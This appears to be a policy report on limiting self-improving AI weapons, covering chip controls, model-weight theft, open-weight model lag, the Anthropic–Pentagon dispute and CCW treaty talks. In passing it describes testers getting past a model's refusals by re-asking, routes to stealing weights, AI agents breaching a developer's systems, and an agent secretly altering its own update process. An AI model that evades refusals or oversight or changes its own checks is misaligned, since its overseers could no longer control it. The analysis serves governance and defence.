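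The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so, which means most weaker states lack the chips to train a leading model, even if they had the engineers.

The effect on China is harder to judge. Its companies have had roughly a seventh of the American supply of chips, yet in early December one of their models was only about three months behind the best American model on the market. The American lead in chips has therefore not produced a comparably large lead in released models. The comparison is rough, because American chips serve many purposes besides training the best models, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

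Self-improvement could make chips matter more. If AI systems take over most of the research, computing power for experiments may become the main limit on progress. A country with seven times as many chips could then run about seven experiments for each one its rival ran. Export controls might slow a rival's self-improving laboratory more than they have slowed its companies so far. They would also give that rival more reason to fear falling behind permanently, and perhaps to sabotage the leader's project.

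### Stealing a finished model

An actor who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only enough computing power to run the model, and the developer could not monitor or restrict the thief's use of it.

RAND's researchers interviewed government and corporate security experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets. The researchers then defined five security levels, each of which should stop stronger attackers than the level below it.

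| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations and disloyal employees | Software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of defence |
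| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in public use, and eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of detailed requirements, but these still have to be put into practice. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

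Everyday practice may fall well short of the upper security levels. *Security*, an undated talk from the research group FAR.AI, reported that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. A state can also try repeatedly to steal the weights. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a state making ten attempts a year would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once within three years.

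There is little public evidence of such theft. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, both after people with authorised access passed them on, and neither case involved a state. The lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring, because several national-security experts told RAND that the public never learns of most attacks by the best-equipped states.

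In October 2026, Cathedral, an outside security start-up, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

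The intrusion showed that a start-up could enter a leading developer's outer network in half a day, though it did not test the defences around the weights. A more serious attacker could also use internal messages to find out which employees have access to the weights and how to deceive or recruit them.

In the other case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the accusation is true, the device could have captured research ideas, which are harder to protect than files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal such ideas, some of which can take only a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

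A method for making AI improve itself could be an idea of this kind. China has the chips and engineers to use it, but a weaker state would gain more from stealing a finished model. A stolen model goes out of date, however. If the length of task that leading models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year, while a stolen copy will stay the same unless the thief has the resources to improve it.

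### Screening users

A developer that rents out its model over the internet can block suspicious requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Anthropic stopped the 2025 espionage campaign this way, but only after the hackers had broken into several networks. These controls work best against groups with no other supplier, since a state that loses its account can switch to a model made by its own companies.

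A rival can also use rented access to build its own model through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese-language opinion column, describes steps that three US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken against distillation. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, says that its progress comes from original design. 佘 points out that Moonshot improved its model again after American companies had tightened their defences.

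This only partly supports Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. New defences in the autumn could not have removed anything the company had learned earlier.

A developer can no longer screen users once it publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a new voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently not yet open ones.

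Open-weight models also help defenders. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, which hosts such models, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. According to the same article, however, a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

### How much time the controls buy

One way to estimate the delay is to measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. For cybersecurity, the main estimates are in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published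 in July.

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | The leader at each time | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
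| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier changes constantly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka finds that several leading open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities was six to ten months for most of 2025, and the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

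These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can fit their models to public tests, deliberately or not. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

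A lag of a few months can still make a large difference at the present rate of progress. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, in line with METR's doubling time, a model six and a half months behind the leader could complete tasks only about a third as long.

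The models that anyone can download also keep getting more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest one. Kimi's weights were published in November, about five months after the closed model came out.

Controls on closed models delay a group that depends on published models by about three months in general ability and five to seven months in cyber attack. If a developer keeps a model to itself before releasing it, that time adds to the delay. Three months, for example, would bring the total delay in cyber attack to eight to ten months.

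The estimate applies best to weaker states and non-state groups. China's government could get a Chinese model directly from its developer without waiting for publication, but weaker actors depend on developers continuing to publish. If Chinese companies stopped, Raschka's figures suggest the delay in general ability would grow from about three months to about six, because the best American open-weight model would become one of the main alternatives.

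### Running a system and improving it

Many groups can afford to run an open-weight model. AISI tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An attempt by GLM-5.2 cost about $46, and one by DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. Neither model came close to finishing. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a strong closed model up to step 11 and then stalled, although the network had no active defenders.

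AI systems can already carry out smaller parts of an attack. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security fixes that had not yet reached users and identified the flaws they repaired.

The largest models need more equipment. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips barely holds that much, so a group that wanted to run the model privately would probably need two. The group could instead rent access from Moonshot, but then Moonshot could see what the group was doing. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $10 per million of output.

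Whether a weaker actor could run a self-improving system depends mainly on the kind of system. A drone that adjusts its radio settings in flight needs very little computing power. A cyber agent that saves useful programs and rewrites its own instructions needs only somewhat more than an ordinary agent does. With $1 million, a group could pay for more than 20,000 attempts like the one GLM-5.2 made on AISI's network and let the agent keep whatever worked.

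The same $1 million is about 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4, which is several generations old. A system that designs its successors would have to train and compare many models, so the shortage of chips would limit this form of self-improvement most. Weaker actors' models would also be worse at research. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch's staff gave six AI models tasks from their own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. Weaker states and armed groups are therefore likely to obtain the forms of self-improvement that give a modest advantage, but not the form that might give a decisive one.

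States that cannot obtain such a system could still buy products designed by someone else's. Libya's government obtained the Turkish-made Kargu-2 without a drone industry of its own, and the Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments that could not have written it. A finished drone or intrusion tool does not reveal the model that designed it, so controls on chips and weights would not prevent such a sale. Governments would have to control the export of the product itself.

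### Whether a supplier can refuse its own government

Of these controls, only conditions of use directly target the state that hosts the developer. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether they work.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a website that covers AI disputes, summarises the court's account of how the case arose. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so this wording would have removed Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare.

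On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept the new wording within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

When the war on Iran began on 28 February, two days after the refusal, Maven reportedly still ran Claude. In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model cannot easily check whether the customer obeys its conditions.

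Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk.

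According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority that upheld Anthropic's designation accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a supplier needs some of that ability to enforce its conditions. If the ruling stands, a company that keeps the technical means to stop uses it has forbidden gives the government a reason to exclude it as a supplier.

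On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided by 20 November, and appears not to have done so by early December. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

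The dispute shows that an American company can refuse, at least if it can afford to lose the government's business. Anthropic kept its two limits, and nobody forced it to supply Claude without them. The dispute also shows that a company is much less able to stop the government from acting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have the same score on Epoch's cybersecurity index, so the Pentagon would lose little cyber ability by changing suppliers. A refusal would have more effect if the company refusing had a long lead or if all the leading companies set the same limits.

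Anthropic's limits would also not have restricted most self-improving weapons. They concerned domestic surveillance and killing without human control, and neither necessarily covers a cyber agent that rewrites its own code to disable a foreign power grid. A public refusal is harder to imagine in China, because a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

### Models that stay inside the company

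A developer can avoid arguments about terms by not releasing a model at all. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly consider some of their strongest models too unsafe to release. Keeping these models internal denies them to foreign governments and criminals unless someone steals them. Raschka notes that the private models may have reached today's scores well before any public model did.

This control does little to prevent self-improvement, because a company can still use an internal model to help build the next one. The company may end up with a more capable system that fewer outsiders have examined. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

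Withholding a model from release does not keep it from the host government, which can ask for private access or use its legal powers. RAND warns that model weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically, and its list of threats includes a military takeover. An unreleased model could therefore become available to one government and nobody else.

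### Bills before Congress

New laws could give the US government more control over developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most relevant of the three to self-improvement because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see work on unreleased models. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

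Nothing in Transformer's account suggests that any of the three would limit what the armed forces may do with a model. A rule about release might not cover a private delivery to the Pentagon, depending on how the law defined release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but a government-ordered attack would be intended. The Senate's defence bill comes closer to regulating military use because it sets testing rules for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon directive it draws on excludes cyber systems.

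The proposals could still affect military use indirectly. If a regulator slowed the growth of capabilities or blocked a dangerous model, the Pentagon would have less to buy. But a president who wanted the model for the armed forces could press for an exemption, and the regulator would be part of the same executive branch.

### Whether it helps to restrain only outsiders

The main objection to access controls is that they don't cover the governments best placed to use a self-improving system in an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues largely design their strategy around this limit, with controls on chips, weights and users to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and threats of sabotage to restrain the superpowers.

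The objection is correct about the host state and mostly correct about China, which has its own models and enough chips to stay within months of the leaders. But the number of other actors still matters, because the argument for expecting an attack requires only one attacker.

In an illustrative case, each of two leading states has a 1% chance per year of attacking with a self-improving system, and each of twenty weaker actors has a 0.2% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 45%. Controls that kept all twenty weaker actors from obtaining such a system for the whole period would reduce it to 18%, but controls that delayed them by six months would reduce it only to 44%.

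The open-weight figures are much closer to the second case, at least for cyber agents that run on published models. Chip controls are closer to the first for systems that design their own successors, since most countries have no prospect of building the necessary data centres soon. Burdette and Demelash expect a state with a monopoly on powerful AI to be more willing to attack to keep it, so controls that permanently exclude twenty weak actors could also increase the danger from a strong one.

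A delay is more useful for defence than for prevention. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a model that finds them too. In Epoch's Firefox test, though, the open-weight model identified the flaws from the repairs. A few months' warning therefore helps an organisation that installs updates within days far more than one that installs them once a year.

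## Norms and treaties on weapons that change themselves

Controls on chips and model weights do little to stop a government that already has a self-improving system or can build one. Law and shared norms could still limit how that government uses it. No treaty in force specifically regulates weapons that change themselves, but diplomats have discussed them for several years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). There is direct evidence of what states proposed and refused in those talks, but the only guide to whether a rule would hold in a war is how rules on other weapons have fared.

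### China's five traits

In 2022 China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- lethality: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill
- autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started
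- indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions and targets
- evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations"

China suggested a treaty against weapons that have all five of these traits: they are lethal, operate without human control, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and evolve. Here, evolving means learning in the field and gaining abilities beyond what anyone expected. The proposal was modelled on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Very few weapons would have all five traits.

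| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Evolves | Has all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm that learns to attack new targets, with a recall signal | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Missile with frozen software and no recall signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simple anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

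A rule on self-modification should cover the swarm, but the swarm's makers could avoid the ban by adding a recall signal, even one that jamming would often block. The landmine has four of the five traits but falls outside the ban because it never learns. A weapon with all five would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, so a state would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

The evolution trait also has a loophole, because makers who expect a drone to learn almost anything can say that nothing it learned exceeded their expectations. China acknowledged part of this problem by encouraging more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China kept the cumulative test through the 2025 talks, and the test excludes many of the capabilities China is developing. If lethality and evolution were enough,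 the proposal would cover the learning swarm. Still, a major military power has accepted in writing that a weapon's ability to change itself can be part of the case for banning it.

### The clause on mission parameters

A more useful text came from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which worked from 2024 to 2026 on a list of elements for a possible agreement. Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The clause expressly includes changes made through real-time machine learning. Under a separate paragraph, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

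Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy radars inside a 20-kilometre square within 30 minutes. Under the clause, the drone could not decide to attack fuel trucks or to keep hunting outside the square. It could learn a new way around jamming, because that would leave the mission unchanged. But suppose the drone learns that generator lorries usually stand beside radars, and starts to treat every generator lorry as a radar. It still has orders to attack only radars, but it now attacks lorries too. A lawyer could argue either that the mission had changed or that the drone was just making mistakes.

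The word "significantly" leaves room for dispute, as "substantially" does in the Pentagon's directive. The draft also says that states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than "must". The clause would not affect a state that used a self-improving system in a guarded laboratory and deployed only products that could no longer change themselves.

### From the draft to the September report

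By June 2026 the clause had become somewhat more detailed. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, describes the June version as barring substantial changes to an operating weapon's targets or mission parameters unless a person made or approved them. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep the draft's four measures for human control, which its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies as paragraph 36(a) to (d). The clause was still in the draft on 1 September. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists among the draft's safeguards that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters.

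The group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September. Accounts conflict about whether the clause survived. 한겨레21 compared the June draft with the published report and found the clause gone. Yet hours before the adoption, according to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye told the group that paragraph 36(d), as it understood it, did not preclude "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Its examples were self-protection and navigation.

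Türkiye's statement suggests that paragraph 36 still dealt with mission parameters in some form that afternoon. Delegates may have cut the clause in the evening session, or a weaker sentence may have replaced it earlier. The letter (d) does not show which happened, because the fourth measure in the December draft concerned switching a weapon off.

Türkiye's reading would allow weapons to learn a good deal in the field. For example, if a commander authorises attacks on any military vehicle within 100 kilometres for six hours, a drone can change its behaviour many times without exceeding those limits. Türkiye also said that the report created no new legal obligations and should not lead to a binding treaty.

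한겨레21 reports that the group dropped several other safeguards from the June draft:

- a ban on using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires
- a requirement that such weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable
- a review of modifications that affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets
- a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself

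A weapon that changes itself would have had the most difficulty satisfying all four. Israel objected to the ban on unanticipated effects, arguing that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

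In the argument over predictability, Türkiye said that it was unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from a learning system such as AI. Pakistan agreed, but answered that a weapon still had to be predictable. This requirement is hard to apply to a weapon that learns in the field, because earlier tests prove much less about the weapon once it has changed.

Delegates also argued over word order. The final report uses "control and human judgement" instead of the older "human judgement and control". Portugal, Pakistan and others had wanted to keep the older phrase because they feared that "control" without "human" in front of it might include control by a machine. Greece also preferred it but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercised the control, according to another UN transcript. The difference would matter if the owner of a self-improving weapon wanted a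 second AI system to approve the weapon's changes to itself.

These deletions do not make indiscriminate weapons lawful, because the law of war applies with or without the report. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the agreed elements "a monumental result". The following week, he told delegates that these elements included a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes his speech and the replies. Austria complained there of "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute, but still wanted to start treaty negotiations based on the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) expresses much the same view.

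### The November conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that after an all-night session they agreed on 21 November to spend two more years on a possible accord. They left the accord's legal form undecided. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites The Guardian's report that an overwhelming majority of states wanted a mandate for a binding treaty. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

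Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night of talks. At about 2:00 the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of this happened behind closed doors, but the agreed text matches his account of the outcome.

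The main participants disagreed at the start. In November 2025, 156 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for the group's work to be completed. The Lieber Institute notes that the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. The institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 American diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

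| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposes fixed standards of human control as unnecessary under existing law and a possible limit on legitimate weapons |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of human control |
| China | Supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept |
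| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Wanted a binding treaty negotiated within one year |
| ICRC | Wants a binding treaty negotiated in 2027, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |

The ICRC would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day would not qualify, because it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time of the strike. This rule would limit the harm from a drone that learned badly, which would have fewer lawful targets to confuse with civilian ones. The December draft contained such a limit, but the draft the ICRC commented on in August no longer did.

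States that want stricter rules could write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then agree without Russian or American consent. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties, and several European states have left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they fear Russia. A treaty on self-modifying weapons would probably also begin without the states best able to build them.

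### Promises without legal force

Governments have also made political commitments, which carry no legal penalty. The most relevant is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, states should make sure, for example by monitoring, that the critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI have not deteriorated. They should also have ways to switch off a deployed system that behaves unexpectedly.

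The declaration thus accepts that armed forces may use systems that keep learning. The CCW clause would have required a person to be involved before a weapon changed its mission, whereas monitoring may reveal a bad change only after the weapon has acted on it. Monitoring may be enough for a navigation system that updates over months, but it would help much less with a drone that learns the wrong target ten minutes before it strikes.

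Support for broader statements has shrunk. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. About as many endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not. These documents contained little about self-modification, so the trend is better evidence of falling interest in common rules than of any decision about learning weapons.

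The United States and China have agreed on one specific limit, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this at a meeting in Peru in November 2024. Neither government gave up much, since leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves. The statement created no inspections, and it does not rule out AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack. It also does not cover a cyber agent that breaks into a rival's nuclear command network, though such an agent could cause a nuclear crisis without making the decision to launch.

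A proposal from the AI industry comes closer to addressing self-improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI developers to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

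Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to cooperate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing attack code without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity might slow general progress while attack skills kept growing.

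The proposal could restrain systems that design their successors, which the CCW texts do not cover. But it has not been adopted, and it is addressed to companies, so a government laboratory would be outside it unless the government chose to join. It would also have no effect on a small drone that learns in flight, since building one would not require a model near the limit.

### When arms control works

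In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth draw on past successes and failures to argue that the success of arms control depends partly on whether states want a limit and whether the limit is practical. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. For a limit to be practical, they need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the ability to keep their own forces within it, and some way to check that others comply. An agreement is also easier when only a few countries have to join.

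Their conditions give different answers for different self-improving systems.

| Condition | Drones that learn to choose targets in flight | Cyber agents that improve their own tools | Systems that design their successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest where overnight updates are good enough | Probably high | Possibly very high |
| Clear line | Fairly clear if all changes to targeting software are banned | Poor, since ordinary coding agents also write tools | Poor, since AI companies do this for civilian reasons |
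| Ability to comply | Good, because makers can freeze the software | Uncertain once an agent is inside many networks | Uncertain, especially where private companies do the work |
| Ability to check | Poor before a war, better once somebody captures a drone | Very poor | Some, because the largest projects need large data centres |
| Countries needed | Many | Many | Few |

A ban on drones learning in flight how to choose targets has the best prospects, mainly because armies would give up little. Engineers could still retrain a drone every night, and the drone could still learn to navigate or resist jamming. The ban's main weakness is that learning in the field could become more valuable during a war, and a state that had given up little in peacetime might then decide that the ban put it at too great a disadvantage.

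The prospects for a treaty are hardest to judge for systems that design their successors. Few countries can build one, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the capability. If both governments believed that such a system might escape control, they would also share a reason to stop. But each would be giving up a possible source of enormous military and commercial power, and cheating by either one would be very dangerous because so few countries are involved and the stakes are so high.

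Public horror has so far put little pressure on states to restrict these weapons. People can see what gas or a landmine does to a body, but a drone that has retrained itself leaves the same wounds as any other drone. Campaigners would therefore have to persuade people to object to how the weapon learned to choose its targets.

The CCW decides by consensus, so the number of countries is a serious obstacle to a strict rule. If ten states with advanced weapons programmes each have a 90% chance of accepting such a rule, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten accept is only 35%. One country's open refusal can also spare others from stating their own objections, as may have happened when Russia held out in November.

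### Checking software that can change

An inspector can check whether software has changed without reading it. A computer can calculate a file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anybody alters even one character of the file. The inspector records the fingerprint of a drone's approved targeting software and calculates it again on a later visit. If the two match, the software is the same. The inspected state doesn't have to reveal how its weapon works, which matters because Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the CCW report should require states to share source code or training data.

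The fingerprint shows that something changed, but not whether the change was important. It would therefore work much better for enforcing a rule against any change to targeting software after launch than a rule against "significant" changes. To enforce the softer rule, inspectors would have to run both versions through many tests, with the owner's permission.

Inspectors could also check a random sample instead of every weapon. If 5% of a large drone fleet carried forbidden learning software, a sample of 60 drones would have a 95% chance of including at least one that carried it. But this works only if the state cannot replace the software before the inspectors arrive or after they leave. Replacing it might take only minutes per drone, whereas a country that breaks a limit on missiles needs months or years to build more. The state could also keep the forbidden version on a disk that inspectors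 never find, so a fleet could pass inspection and still use that software in a war a few days later.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest four ways to make checks on military AI more practical. States could accept intrusive inspections, limit a weapon's physical features, regulate its observable behaviour, or restrict the computing infrastructure behind it.

Physical limits could make forbidden updates harder. Drone makers might store targeting software in memory that the drone cannot overwrite, and add a seal that breaks if someone replaces the chip. This would hinder learning in the field, but a state could still fit new chips in wartime. A drone's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it has changed its own software, because a drone that suddenly attacks a new target may have learned to do so, received new orders or made a mistake. Limits on computing power are suited to large projects that design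 successor AI systems, but not to small updates on board a drone.

The best evidence might come from captured weapons. If investigators recovered two drones that left the same factory with the same software, and their learned parameters differed, at least one must have changed after leaving the factory. Maintenance records could help show whether engineers had updated it or it had learned in flight. The attacker could prevent this comparison by encrypting the drones' memory or erasing it on impact. Investigators would also get the evidence only after the attack, so it might support punishment but would not prevent the first use.

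A self-improving system could make it hard for even an honest government to prove compliance. The government might freeze its drones, open its bases to inspectors and sincerely believe it had no forbidden software, while an agent in one of its laboratories had changed the update process unnoticed. Inspectors, who normally look for deception, would also need to check whether the state understood its own system.

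### What the public will accept

Public opinion can strengthen a norm and has some standing in law. The December draft repeats an old principle of the law of war, often called the Martens clause, under which people remain protected by "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that public opposition is evidence of that conscience. In a late 2020 Ipsos poll in 28 countries for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it.

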